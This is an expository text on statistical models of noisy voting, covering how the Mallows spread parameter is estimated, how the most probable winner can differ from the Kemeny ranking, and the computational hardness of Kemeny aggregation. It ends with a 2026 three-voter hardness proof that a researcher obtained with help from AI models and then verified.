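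But local stability, which keeps outside alternatives from affecting the order of neighbors, is an odd requirement for an estimator. In the nine-voter example, the votes about d are evidence about whether a or b is better, if voters find large differences easier to see. If voters order neighbors correctly with probability 0.6, the estimate is bacd, but deleting d changes it to abc. A group looking for a fair compromise may well want to keep a hopeless candidate from affecting the order of the leaders, but a group looking for the truth would be discarding evidence by doing so.

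## Estimating the spread parameter from votes, 1986 to 2026

We can find the Kemeny ranking without knowing θ, but we need θ to decide how far to trust it. Voters don't report their own error rates, so we have to infer θ from how much the votes disagree.

Michael Fligner and Joseph Verducci described the standard fit in 1986. One first finds a central ranking, then chooses θ so that the model's expected distance from it equals the average distance of the votes.

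### Matching the average distance

The Kemeny ranking maximizes the log-likelihood, −θ × K(r) − n ln Z(θ), for every positive θ. We can therefore fix the centre at the Kemeny ranking, with score K, and maximize over θ alone. Setting the derivative to zero gives

−Z′(θ)/Z(θ) = K/n.

Z is the sum of e^(−θd) over all rankings, and differentiating each term with respect to θ multiplies it by −d. The left side is therefore the sum of d × e^(−θd)/Z, which is the expected distance of a vote from the centre. The right side is the average distance of the actual votes.

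This equation has only one solution. The derivative of the expected distance with respect to θ is minus the variance of d, so the expected distance always falls as θ rises. (Derivatives of ln Z give means and variances in this way for every exponential family, the class of distributions in which a parameter multiplies a summary of the data in the exponent.) With M = m(m − 1)/2 pairs, the expected distance is M/2 at θ = 0 and approaches zero as θ grows. The average distance from a Kemeny ranking always lies in this range, because the scores of a ranking and its reverse add up to nM, so a Kemeny ranking, which has the lowest score, scores at most nM/2. If the votes are unanimous, the average is zero and the estimate of θ is infinite.

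For three candidates, building the vote by insertion gives an expected distance of

φ/(1 + φ) + (φ + 2φ²)/(1 + φ + φ²).

The 13 votes have a Kemeny score of 14, so their average distance from abc is 14/13, or 1.077. The formula gives an expected distance of 1.048 at φ = 0.6 and 1.179 at φ = 0.7. Narrowing the interval gives φ = 0.62 and θ = 0.48.

The Kemeny ranking can be hard to find when there are many candidates. According to Meilă's *(Bayesian) Statistics with Rankings*, Fligner and Verducci's shortcut was to order the candidates by Borda score. With unlimited votes from a Mallows model, this finds the true centre. With 13 votes it gives bac, which has a score of 17, and the estimate of φ becomes 0.81.

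### What 0.62 means for thirteen voters

A voter with φ = 0.62 orders neighboring candidates correctly with probability 0.62 and the best and worst candidates with probability 0.69. Such a voter agrees only weakly with the consensus ranking, reversing 36 percent of the pairs on average, compared with 50 percent for someone voting at random.

The fit reproduces the average distance but not much else about these votes:

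| Distance from abc | Votes cast | Votes expected at φ = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 |

Once we fix the centre, the estimate depends only on the votes' total distance from it. Marden calls this a substantial reduction of the data to a single number. Any 13 votes with a Kemeny score of 14 would give the same φ, whether or not a Mallows model could plausibly have produced them. If φ were 0.62 and the centre were abc, the chance that none of the 13 votes would be at distance 1 would be about 1 in 500.

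Thirteen votes are also too few to estimate θ precisely, even if the model is right. When the centre is known and n is fairly large, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(n × Var(d)). Here Var(d) is 0.83, so the standard error is 0.30. The usual 95 percent interval for θ runs from −0.12 to 1.07, which includes zero, the value for random voting.

That calculation overstates the evidence for a shared ranking, because it treats abc as known when we chose it to fit the votes. A fairer comparison is with 13 people who rank three candidates at random. The Kemeny score is 14 or less in 34 percent of all possible profiles, so random voters would agree at least this closely about a third of the time. The votes are therefore poor evidence that the group shares any ranking.

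### Why θ comes out too high

Tang proved that the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is too high on average for any number of votes. Much of the error in small samples comes from fitting the centre and the spread to the same votes. The Kemeny ranking minimises the total distance to the votes, so this distance is usually smaller than the total distance from the true centre, and never larger. This makes the votes appear to agree more than they do, which raises the estimate of θ.

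With a single vote, the estimate of θ is infinite however careless the voter was, because the vote is its own Kemeny ranking, at distance zero. If 13 voters rank three candidates at random, the true θ is zero, but the estimate is always positive. The voters make 39 pairwise comparisons in total, and the Kemeny ranking disagrees with at most 19 of them, whereas a ranking fixed in advance would disagree with 19.5 on average.

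Some bias remains even if we know the centre, because the estimate of θ rises more when the average distance falls than it drops when the distance rises by the same amount. Suppose the true value is 0.48 and chance moves the average distance of 13 votes up or down by 0.25, about one standard deviation. The lower average gives an estimate of 0.80 and the higher one gives 0.19. Their midpoint is 0.495, which is 0.015 above the true value, a small difference compared with the standard error of 0.30.

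Tang's theorem gives the direction of the bias but no useful measure of its size. Strictly speaking, the average estimate is infinite, because unanimous votes produce an infinite estimate and always have some probability.

Both sources of bias shrink as votes accumulate. Tang expected the error to shrink like 1/√n but left the rate as an open problem. We can expect this rate because, with enough votes, the Kemeny ranking is almost certainly the true centre. The estimate is then almost certainly the same as if we had known the centre, and the standard error above applies.

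### One vote over many candidates

More candidates can also make the estimate more precise. *Estimation in exponential families on permutations* (Mukherjee, 2013) shows that if we know the centre, we can estimate θ as accurately as we like from a single ranking of enough candidates.

Each step of the insertion procedure is independent of the earlier ones, so a single vote on 100 candidates contains 99 separate observations of how easily the voter makes mistakes. At φ = 0.5, such a vote carries as much information about θ as roughly 250 votes on three candidates, and it estimates φ with a standard error of about 0.04.

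*Optimal Learning for Mallows Block Model* (Busa-Fekete, Fotakis and colleagues, 2019) shows that when the central ranking is known, the error in estimating φ from n votes over m candidates is at most of order 1/√(nm). Ten times as many candidates therefore improve the estimate about as much as ten times as many voters.

But we seldom know the centre. Mukherjee notes that estimating it from one ranking seems impossible, unless the spread is so small that the ranking is a reasonable guess. Finding the centre requires several votes, and more as m grows.

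In Mukherjee's motivating example, we do have a centre in mind. On December 1, 1969, the United States government drew 366 birthdays from a box to decide the order in which young men would be drafted for the Vietnam War. There was only one draw, but critics suspected that late birthdays came up early. The natural centre is therefore the calendar in reverse, and a fair draw corresponds to θ = 0. Stephen Fienberg found a correlation of −0.226 between birthdays and draft numbers, which a fair draw would be very unlikely to produce.

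That correlation is based on Spearman's distance, for which Z has no simple formula. Mukherjee avoids Z by considering two candidates at a time. If the other candidates' positions are fixed, these two have only two possible orders, and the ratio of the orders' probabilities doesn't involve Z. Multiplying the probabilities of the observed orders over all pairs gives a substitute for the likelihood, which we can maximize over θ. Mukherjee and Tagami later derived confidence intervals from this method in *Inference on a class of exponential families on permutations* (2023).

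### Comparing φ between elections

An estimate of φ is hard to interpret without the number of candidates, because the same φ implies less relative disagreement in a longer ranking. Boehmer and colleagues use a normalized parameter, norm-φ, which equals twice the expected share of reversed pairs and so runs from 0 for unanimity to 1 for uniformly random votes. When φ = 0.5, norm-φ is 0.60 with three candidates, 0.32 with ten and 0.04 with 100.

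Boehmer and colleagues treated each day's Spotify chart as a vote on songs. They estimated φ at around 0.6 for profiles with 50 to 60 songs and around 0.8 for those with 160. Relative disagreement was about the same in both groups, so the higher φ does not mean that listeners' tastes were less stable in the larger profiles.

The choice of parameter matters most in simulations, where researchers generate artificial voters to test a voting rule or an algorithm. The table starts from the estimate for the 13 voters and adds candidates while holding either φ at 0.62 or norm-φ at 0.72.

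| Candidates | Pairs reversed at φ = 0.62 | Best candidate first at φ = 0.62 | φ when norm-φ = 0.72 | Best candidate first when norm-φ = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 50% | 0.62 | 50% |
| 10 | 23% | 38% | 0.81 | 22% |
| 100 | 3% | 38% | 0.97 | 3% |

With φ fixed, the extra candidates hardly affect the top of the ranking. With norm-φ fixed, the share of reversed pairs stays at 36 percent, but the best candidate comes first much less often. Boehmer and colleagues compare this to adding candidates of random quality, some of whom are nearly as good as the leader. They tested the comparison by generating votes on 200 candidates and deleting candidates at random. Under the normalized model only, the top candidate then had nearly the same number of first places as in votes generated directly for the smaller number of candidates.

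Neither parameter keeps everything constant, so a researcher has to choose which feature to hold fixed. Many have fixed φ without discussing the choice. Boehmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which a new algorithm beat its rival for low values of φ with ten candidates, and for a wider range of φ with twenty. This could mean that the algorithm performs better on large problems, or that it does well when voters mostly agree and the same φ produces more agreement with twenty candidates.

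When there are many candidates, drawing φ at random between 0 and 1 mostly produces profiles with little disagreement. With 100 candidates, half of the draws give profiles in which voters reverse 2 percent of the pairs or fewer, and fewer than 3 percent of draws give as much relative disagreement as the 13 voters show. Drawing norm-φ at random instead spreads the profiles evenly between unanimous and completely random votes. No simple formula converts norm-φ back to φ, but φ rises with norm-φ, so a computer can find it by bisection.

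### A separate spread for each position

A single φ implies that voters are equally careful at every position. Fligner and Verducci relaxed this in what statisticians now call the generalized Mallows model. The voter again fills the ranking from the top, sometimes passing over better candidates, but each position j has its own φⱼ. An electorate that agrees on the winner and little else would have a low φ₁ and higher values further down. Meilă describes θⱼ = −ln φⱼ as the price of an error in filling position j. (In another version, each candidate has its own price instead.)

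For a given centre, this model is as easy to fit as the original. The log-likelihood splits into one term for each position, so we can treat each position separately, matching the expected number of candidates passed over to the observed average.

If the centre is abc, the five bca voters pass over one candidate for first place and the two cab voters pass over two, for an average of 9/13 per voter. For second place, only the bca voters pass over a candidate, for an average of 5/13. The resulting estimates, φ₁ = 0.619 and φ₂ = 0.625, are almost equal, so the second parameter adds almost nothing.

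When positions have different spreads, the best centre need not be the Kemeny ranking, because errors at different positions reduce the likelihood by different amounts. With bca as the centre, voters pass over an average of 14/13 alternatives when choosing first place, slightly worse than choosing at random. The best fit is therefore φ₁ = 1, unless we let voters be systematically wrong. For second place, only the two cab voters make a mistake, which gives φ₂ = 0.18. The 13 votes are 8.5 times as probable under this fit as under the best fit with abc, and no other centre gives a better fit.

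Thirteen votes are too few to support the new estimate. It is also hard to believe, since it would mean that these people chose their favorite at random and then ordered the other two candidates with great care. But the example shows that the equivalence between the Kemeny ranking and maximum likelihood depends on all positions having the same spread.

It also explains why the generalized model's centre and spreads must be fitted together. *Consensus ranking under the exponential model* (Meilă, Phadnis and colleagues, 2012) showed that a joint search can find the exact maximum. The search may have to examine all m! rankings, but it is practical when the votes are concentrated around the centre.

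The estimate of θ can also depend on how many places on each ballot are used. In 1980, 15,449 members of the American Psychological Association voted for a president from five candidates, and only 5,738 of them ranked all five. Tang fitted a version of the model designed for the top of a very long list, which gave θ = 0.47 using only first places and 0.72 using up to five places. At least part of the rise probably comes from the model rather than from greater agreement about the lower places. The model assumes that a voter could pass over any number of candidates at every place, but someone filling fifth place has only one candidate left, and this lack of choice raises the estimate.

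Estimating more spread parameters can also require more votes. Busa-Fekete and colleagues studied a compromise in which known groups of candidates share a spread. If the centre is known and every group is large, one vote is still enough, because it contains many observations of each group's spread. If every candidate has a separate spread, one vote contains only one observation of each, so estimation again requires many voters.

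### Uncertainty about both parameters

Maximum likelihood gives one ranking and one θ. Calculating the ranking's probability as though that θ were exact ignores the uncertainty in θ. Bayesian methods start with a prior for the ranking and θ and use the votes to update both together.

Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, give every central ranking the same prior probability. Their spread parameter α, which equals θ times the number of candidates, has an exponential prior that declines slowly. Under this uniform prior on rankings, the most probable central ranking is still the Kemeny ranking, whatever the prior on α.

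At φ = 0.62, the ranking abc has probability 0.60. If we instead average over θ, using one of the priors from Vitelli and colleagues (an exponential with rate 0.1), its probability falls to 0.51, so we should be less confident in it. The average value of θ is 0.41, below the maximum-likelihood estimate of 0.48, and there is a 95 percent probability that θ is below about 0.9. Values near zero remain quite plausible, and they make all six rankings almost equally likely.

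With three candidates we can do this calculation directly, but with many there are too many rankings to list, so Vitelli and colleagues use a random walk. At each step, the computer moves one candidate a few places in the current ranking and accepts or rejects the change according to how well the new ranking fits the votes. It then updates α in a similar way. After many steps, the share of time spent on a ranking approximates its probability. We can also use the record of the walk to estimate more practical quantities, such as the probability that a given candidate belongs in the top five.

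The method also works with other distances, including Spearman's, although Z then often has to be approximated. The user still has to choose the distance beforehand.

### Learning the distance as well

Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025), in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, use the votes to estimate both the spread parameter and the distance. They take the number of places each candidate has moved, raise it to a power α, and add the results. This α is unrelated to the one in the Bayesian model. With α = 2, the sum is Spearman's distance. A larger α makes long moves less likely relative to short ones. No value of α gives the Kendall tau distance.

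They again estimate the centre first, choosing the ranking with the smallest total displacement from the votes, which a computer can find quickly. They then estimate α and the spread together. They prove that all three estimates approach the true values as the number of votes n grows, and that the errors in α and the spread shrink like 1/√n. In a small sample, though, their centre may not be the maximum-likelihood one, because they always find it with α = 1.

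They tested the method on experts' rankings of ten American college teams and on people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The last column shows how often each fitted model ordered a pair correctly in votes that the researchers had held back:

| Data | Estimated α | Pairs correct: learned distance | Pairs correct: Kendall tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.44 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Basketball | 1.10 | 59.9% | 56.4% |
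| Sushi | 0.76 | 51.6% | 51.1% |

The improvement is clear for basketball and small for the other two, where both models do little better than chance. For sushi, the Kendall tau model is slightly better at predicting the top choice.

Alimohammadi and Asgari interpret the higher α in basketball as a sign that large upsets are rarer there than in football, but their results for 100 teams make this doubtful. The estimated α was then 0.002 for basketball and 0.003 for football. At values so close to zero, the distance only counts how many teams have moved, so a move of fifty places adds hardly more to it than a move of one. The learned distance still predicted better than Kendall tau, with 96 percent of basketball pairs correct against 92 percent. But α for the same sport can fall from 1.10 to almost zero when the list gets longer, so it isn't a stable property of the sport. Like φ, it seems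 to be comparable only between rankings of similar length.

One objection to Kendall tau is that it counts a swap of adjacent items at the top of the ranking no more than one at the bottom. Alimohammadi and Asgari's distance has the same limitation, even with a learned α, because either swap moves two items one place each. The generalized Mallows model can penalize the two swaps differently.

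## The most likely ranking and the most likely winner, 1988 to 2014

Many groups vote to fill a single post and have no use for a complete ranking. They could still compute the Kemeny ranking and elect the candidate at its top. Young pointed out in 1988 that this candidate may not be the one most likely to be best. With equal priors, the Kemeny ranking is the single most probable ranking, but a candidate's probability of being best adds up all the rankings that place it first:

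P(x is best) ∝ Σ φ^K(r), summed over all rankings r with x first.

The most likely winner may not top the most likely ranking, because the candidate who does may otherwise top only unlikely rankings, while another candidate tops several that are each nearly as likely as the most likely one. The most likely ranking is the same for every φ between 0 and 1, but the most likely winner can change with φ.

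### Sixty voters without a cycle

Young showed this with an example of Condorcet's in which 60 voters rank three candidates. They prefer b to a by 37 to 23, c to a by 31 to 29, and c to b by 31 to 29. These majorities give the Kemeny ranking cba, and c is the Condorcet winner. But c beat each of the others by only two votes, while b beat a by 14. The Borda scores are 66 for b, 62 for c and 52 for a.

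| Ranking | Kemeny score | Probability at φ = 0.5 | Probability at φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cba | 81 | 0.762 | 0.330 |
| bca | 83 | 0.190 | 0.267 |
| bac | 85 | 0.048 | 0.217 |
| cab | 95 | below 0.001 | 0.075 |
| acb | 97 | below 0.001 | 0.061 |
| abc | 99 | below 0.001 | 0.050 |

At φ = 0.5, c is best with probability 0.76. At φ = 0.9, cba is still the most probable ranking, but b is more likely than c to be best, because the two rankings that start with b have a total probability of 0.48 and the two that start with c only 0.41. The votes provide a good deal of evidence that b is better than a, but little about where c belongs. Both rankings that start with b place b above a, as a clear majority of voters did, while cab, one of the two that start with c, does the opposite.

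Dividing the sums for b and c by φ⁸¹ shows that b is the more likely winner when φ² + φ⁴ > 1 + φ¹⁴, which holds for φ above about 0.80. That much noise is plausible for these voters, because matching their average distance from cba gives φ = 0.85. At that value, b is best with probability 0.50 and c with probability 0.45.

### Multiplying the pairs

Young calculated the winner's probability differently. For c, he multiplied the probability that c is better than a, given the votes on that pair, by the corresponding probability that c is better than b. At φ = 0.9, this method gives 0.305 for c, 0.364 for b and 0.083 for a. These add up to 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 is the probability of the two cycles, in which no candidate is better than both others.

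Edith Elkind and Nisarg Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* (2014), observe that Young seems to have used a model in which the truth may be cyclic, although he meant to study rankings. For this reason, they call his analysis of the most likely winner apparently flawed.

With three candidates, the slip does not affect the comparison. If c beats both a and b, either order of a and b completes a ranking. No cycle has a winner, so leaving the cycles out divides all three probabilities by 0.75. That gives 0.41 for c and 0.48 for b, as before.

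With four candidates, one can beat the other three while those three form a cycle, and then the two calculations can disagree. Elkind and Shah give an example with three votes: abcd, dabc and cdba. Candidates a and d each win two contests by 2 to 1 and lose one by 2 to 1, so multiplying the pairs gives them the same probability. But if a is best, the majorities among b, c and d form a cycle, and any ranking of those three must overrule one of them. If d is best, the majorities among a, b and c form the ranking abc. Summing over rankings only therefore makes d more likely than a for every φ between 0 and 1. At φ = 0.5, the probability is 0.36 for d and 0.31 for a.

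### Very noisy votes and the Borda count

In the 60-voter example, the more probable winner under heavy noise was also the Borda winner. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012) proved in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* that this always happens under heavy noise. Their proof sums over rankings only.

Let ε = 1 − φ. When ε is small, φ^K = (1 − ε)^K is close to 1 − εK, with an error of order ε². There are (m − 1)! rankings with x first, so their sum is close to

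(m − 1)! × [1 − ε × (average Kemeny score of the rankings with x first)].

The most probable winner is therefore the candidate whose rankings have the lowest average score. We can find that average pair by pair:

- Every one of these rankings places x above each other candidate y, at a cost of N(y, x) disagreements. Over all y, these costs add up to n(m − 1) minus the Borda score of x.
- For two candidates other than x, half of the rankings use one order and half the other. Such a pair costs n/2 on average, however the votes on it fell, and there are equally many such pairs whichever candidate x is.

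The average score is thus a constant minus the Borda score, and the lowest average belongs to the Borda winner. (If several candidates share the highest Borda score, the terms of order ε² and beyond decide between them. Candidates a and d in the three-vote example both have a Borda score of 5.)

As the noise falls and φ approaches 0, each extra disagreement makes a ranking so much less probable that only the lowest score matters, and the most probable winner is at the top of a Kemeny ranking. So as φ rises from 0 to 1, the criterion shifts from the lowest score among the rankings that put a candidate first to the average score of those rankings.

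The profile determines how close to 1 φ must be. The proof by Procaccia and colleagues guarantees that the Borda winner is the most likely winner once ε is below 2 to the power −nm(m − 1)/2, which for 13 voters and three candidates is about two trillionths. In practice, the Borda count works well when φ is much further from 1. They simulated ten voters and ten candidates, with each raw comparison correct with probability 0.55 (φ = 0.82). The Borda count found the best candidate much more often than Kemeny's rule or plurality did, and almost exactly as often as the optimal method. At an accuracy of 0.6 its lead was smaller, because most of the rules did very well.

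Their interest came from EteRNA, an online game in which thousands of players design RNA molecules. A laboratory can synthesize only a few designs, and the aim is for at least one of them to be excellent. The best choice of k designs is then the k that are individually most likely to be the best. Under heavy noise, these are the k with the highest Borda scores.

Procaccia and colleagues also studied how to identify the first k places in the correct order. Under heavy noise, the best list has the highest total Borda score after subtracting the voters' disagreements with the order within the list. This rule is the Borda count when k = 1 and Kemeny's rule when k = m, and intermediate values of k give a series of rules connecting the two.

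### Thirteen voters

With the Kemeny scores of the 13-voter profile, the sums for the three candidates are

- a: φ¹⁴ + φ²³
- b: φ¹⁶ + φ¹⁷
- c: φ²² + φ²⁵

Candidate a has the best ranking, but b has the two next best, and their average of 16.5 beats a's average of 18.5. The sums for a and b are equal at φ = 0.79:

| φ | a is best | b is best | c is best | Most likely ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
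| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | below 0.01 | abc |
| 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.02 | abc |
| 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.09 | abc |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.20 | abc |

At the fitted value, φ = 0.62, a is clearly ahead. But 0.79 is well within the margin of error of that estimate.

For the 13 voters under heavy noise, the scoring formula above makes b the best single name, with 16 points. The best ordered pair is a followed by b, with 14 + 16 − 5 = 25 points, against 22 for b followed by a. A committee that asks first for a winner and then for a winner and a runner-up can therefore get a different winner the second time, and both answers are correct.

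### Choosing by expected loss

Azari Soufiani and colleagues put both questions into one framework by choosing the decision with the lowest expected loss, whether that decision is a ranking, a winner or something else. When the decision is a winner and the loss is 0 if that candidate is truly best and 1 otherwise, equal priors lead to choosing the candidate most likely to be best.

Some decisions require more than finding the winner but less than getting the whole ranking exactly right. Gordon and Truchon noted that the medals have to be right in Olympic skating, but that lower places also affect skaters' funding and how many competitors a country may send next time. Their loss function counts how many worse skaters are ranked above each skater, and it can give more weight to mistakes about the best skaters.

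For electing a winner, Azari Soufiani and colleagues compared three rules. All three treat voters alike and candidates alike, and under all three, moving a winner up in some votes never makes it lose. They differ as follows:

| Rule | Always elects a Condorcet winner | Reinforcement for winners | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the Kemeny ranking | yes | no | NP-hard |
| Most probable winner, true ranking | no, if φ is above 0.71 | no | NP-hard |
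| Most probable winner, truth may be cyclic | no | no | fast |

(NP-hard means that a fast method for every profile would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.) The last rule is fast because it is the multiplication that Young used. The probability that x is best is the product, over all other candidates y, of

1 / (1 + φ^w), where w = N(x, y) − N(y, x).

This needs only m − 1 factors for each candidate, whereas the second rule sums over (m − 1)! rankings.

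Even a candidate that most voters rank first may not be the most likely winner. In the smallest case of a construction by Azari Soufiani and colleagues, eight voters rank the candidates abc and six rank them bca. Candidate a beats both others by 8 to 6, and b beats c by 14 to 0. The margins are 2, 2 and 14, exactly as in Condorcet's example, so the crossover is again at φ = 0.80, above which b is more likely than a to be best. Adding voters and more candidates like c lowers the threshold towards 1/√2, about 0.71. Whether the rule can fail for smaller φ was left open.

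This example is less damaging than it looks, because if φ were 0.8, the chance that all 14 voters would place b above c would be less than 1 in 1,000. The φ estimated from the votes is about 0.47, and at that value a is well ahead. Condorcet's 60-voter example is more serious, because its votes do look noisy enough for the Condorcet winner to lose. Xia later proved in *Bayesian Estimators As Voting Rules* that no rule of this expected-loss kind satisfies a strict version of Condorcet's criterion.

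Choosing the most probable winner can violate reinforcement. Suppose φ = 0.85 and two groups each cast the 13 votes of the earlier profile. In each group, b is the most probable winner. Merging the groups doubles every Kemeny score, which has the same effect as replacing φ by φ² ≈ 0.72 in the original profile. That is below the crossover, so a becomes the most probable winner. In each group, b led because the two rankings that put b first scored almost as well as abc, and the extra votes make abc more probable relative to them. This is a weak objection to the rule if the aim is to find the best candidate, since more evidence can reasonably change a conclusion.

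The disagreement with Kemeny's rule arises mostly when there are few voters. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that if the votes come from a Mallows model, all three rules elect the true best candidate with probability approaching 1 as the number of voters grows. In 10,000 simulated profiles with five candidates and 100 voters, Kemeny's rule always agreed with a close approximation of the fast rule.

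The agreement can fail if the truth is cyclic. In another simulation by Azari Soufiani and colleagues, each of five candidates was truly better than two others and worse than the remaining two. Kemeny's rule and the same approximation chose different winners in about 30 percent of profiles at φ = 0.1 and 0.5, and in about 10 percent at φ = 0.9, even with up to 2,000 voters. No candidate is best in such a cycle, so neither rule could have chosen a correct winner.

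### Intransitive judgments and unknown noise

Elkind and Shah argue that cyclic judgments can be realistic, not just mathematically convenient. Someone who compares apartments by price, size and location, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three, can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a without making a mistake. A voter may also represent a region whose majority preferences form a cycle. And when there are too many candidates to rank, voters may compare them in pairs and contradict themselves.

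They therefore allow both the truth and the votes to be any set of pairwise judgments, and define the best candidate as the one that is truly better than every other. Such a candidate may not exist. For the 13 voters at φ = 0.62, this model gives a 49 percent chance that no candidate is best, 31 percent that a is, 19 percent that b is and 1 percent that c is. Having no best candidate could make sense for apartments with different strengths, but not for runners ranked by speed.

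Under heavy noise, this model also elects a Borda winner. When noise is very low, it elects the candidate whose defeats have the smallest total margin, a rule that Nicolaus Tideman had proposed for other reasons. Among the 13 voters, a's only defeat is by one vote, b's is by three and c's is by nine, so a wins at this noise level, as it does under Kemeny's rule.

The user still needs a value for φ. Elkind and Shah object to estimating it from the votes because a wrong estimate can lead to the wrong winner. Their "agnostic" rule instead returns every candidate that is the most probable winner for at least one φ between 0 and 1. It returns a and b for the 13 voters, and b and c for Condorcet's 60 voters.

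Two candidates can change places only at values of φ where their probabilities are equal. There are finitely many such values, so it is enough to test one φ between each neighboring pair of them. If cycles are allowed, a computer can do this quickly even with many candidates.

Elkind and Shah found that their rule is usually decisive. They simulated Mallows votes with five or seven voters and as many candidates, drawing 5,000 profiles for each setting. The rule returned fewer than 1.3 candidates on average when they assumed a true ranking and fewer than 1.2 when they allowed cycles. In more than 80 percent of profiles it returned only one candidate, which means the value of φ does not affect the winner in those profiles.

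When it returns two, the group still has to choose between them. We can instead average over φ, but this requires assuming a prior for φ. Given the 13 votes and the prior from Vitelli and colleagues that lowered the probability of abc to 0.51, the probability of being best is 0.55 for a, 0.37 for b and 0.08 for c.

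## Computing the Kemeny ranking: hardness proofs and algorithms, 1989 to 2026

For three or four candidates, we can find a Kemeny ranking by scoring every possible ranking. With 20 candidates there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings, and a computer that scored a billion per second would need 77 years. Better methods finish in seconds on many real profiles with hundreds of candidates. But nobody knows a method that is fast on every profile, and there is strong evidence that none exists, even for three voters.

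### Reversing the cheapest majorities

The Kemeny scores of two rankings differ only in the margins of the majorities they overrule, so we can replace the ballots with a graph. Each candidate is a point, and each majority is an arrow from the preferred candidate to the other one, labelled with the margin. Tied pairs get no arrow. Finding a Kemeny ranking means reversing arrows with the smallest possible total margin so that no cycles remain. Computer scientists call this the feedback arc set problem.

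In the example with 13 voters, we reverse only the arrow with margin 1. With more candidates, cycles can overlap, and the set of reversals that removes every cycle with the smallest total margin need not include the weakest arrow, as in the example with 25 voters.

We can also construct votes from a graph. McGarvey's theorem of 1953, which Bernard Debord extended in 1987, implies that a profile exists for any given arrows and margins, provided the margins are all even or all odd. A fast method for computing Kemeny rankings would therefore let us solve the feedback arc set problem quickly on any directed graph. We would give every arrow a margin of 2, construct votes with those margins and compute their Kemeny ranking.

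That problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" here means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem can be solved quickly. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick concluded in 1989 that computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard too.

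### How few voters are enough?

With one voter, the Kemeny ranking is that voter's ballot. With two, both ballots are Kemeny rankings, because any ranking must disagree with one of the voters on each pair they order differently. Adding two voters whose ballots are the reverse of each other leaves every pairwise margin unchanged, so a hardness proof for n voters also applies to n + 2, n + 4 and so on.

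Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard for four voters, and Therese Biedl and colleagues fixed a small error in the proof in 2009. Georg Bachmeier and colleagues later gave a simple explanation of the result. Placing an extra candidate in the middle of every arrow of a graph makes the cycles longer but doesn't change the minimum number of arrows we must reverse to remove all cycles. Four ballots are always enough to produce the resulting graph.

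An odd number of voters can't tie, so every two candidates have an arrow between them, which makes the graph a tournament. A hardness proof must then connect even unrelated candidates, and the extra arrows may create unwanted cycles. Jørgen Bang-Jensen and Carsten Thomassen asked in 1992 whether the problem is still NP-hard for tournaments. Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman found a proof that used randomness, Noga Alon removed the randomness in 2006, and Vincent Conitzer soon gave a short explicit construction. In 2019 Bachmeier and colleagues showed that seven ballots can produce a slight variant of Conitzer's tournaments, which left only the cases of three and five voters unresolved.

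We can prove that some ranking has a score of at most 60 by producing one, but to prove that b comes first in a Kemeny ranking, we must also show that no ranking with someone else on top is better. Edith Hemaspaandra, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel proved in 2005 that deciding whether a given candidate comes first in a Kemeny ranking is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, the class of problems a computer could solve quickly if it could submit one batch of NP questions and get all the answers at once.

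### Three voters, July 2026

Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, answered a question that Dwork and colleagues had left open for 25 years. Adding two opposite ballots does not change the Kemeny ranking, so the problem is also NP-hard for five voters. The proof's central step, a reduction that translates another hard problem into votes, came from GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, a mode of OpenAI's Codex that lets the model use many subagents.

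Peters had been asking language models about the five-voter case for some time, with little success. This time he included Conitzer's paper and the one by Bachmeier and colleagues in the prompt, and warned the model not to try to produce Conitzer's tournaments with fewer voters. After about six hours and 45 minutes of autonomous work, the model had a complicated reduction for five voters that used 26 candidates for each vertex of the graph. Peters then asked GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to simplify it over many rounds. Claude made little progress on three voters but left notes and scripts, which Peters gave to GPT with the five-voter proof. About four hours later, GPT reported that it might have the result for three voters.

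The result was correct. Peters, who also wrote the paper, describes the simplification as the main human contribution to the mathematics. Peters then formalized the correctness proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with help from Claude models.

Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proved the same theorem independently and had nearly finished the manuscript when Peters's preprint appeared. Madarasi also showed that, with three voters, deciding who can win is Θ₂ᵖ-complete, and that even checking whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is hard.

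| Number of voters | Finding a Kemeny ranking | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | easy | follows directly from the definition |
| 4, 6, 8, … | NP-hard | Dwork and colleagues, 2001 |
| 7, 9, 11, … | NP-hard | Bachmeier and colleagues, 2019 |
| 3 and 5 | NP-hard | Peters and Madarasi, 2026 |

### How a cut becomes a ranking

Both proofs start from the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into a left and a right side so that as many links as possible run between the sides. In a triangle, for example, at most two of the three links can run between the sides. This problem is NP-hard.

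The building block of Peters's reduction is a profile with six candidates and three votes:

aefbcd, bdface, cdeabf

The votes split 2 to 1 on every pair. The majorities follow alphabetical order except that d beats a, e beats b and f beats c. They contain three cycles, one on a, b and d, one on b, c and e, and one on c, d and f. No two of these cycles share a pair, and every ranking must reverse at least one majority in each, so it reverses at least three in all. Only abcdef and daebfc reverse exactly three, so they are the Kemeny rankings. Each has a score of 18, one for each of the 15 pairs plus one for each reversed majority. None of the six has the same position in both rankings.

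The block therefore has two equally good rankings. Peters gives each point of the network its own block, with abcdef meaning "left" and daebfc meaning "right", and arranges the majorities so that the blocks follow one another in a fixed order.

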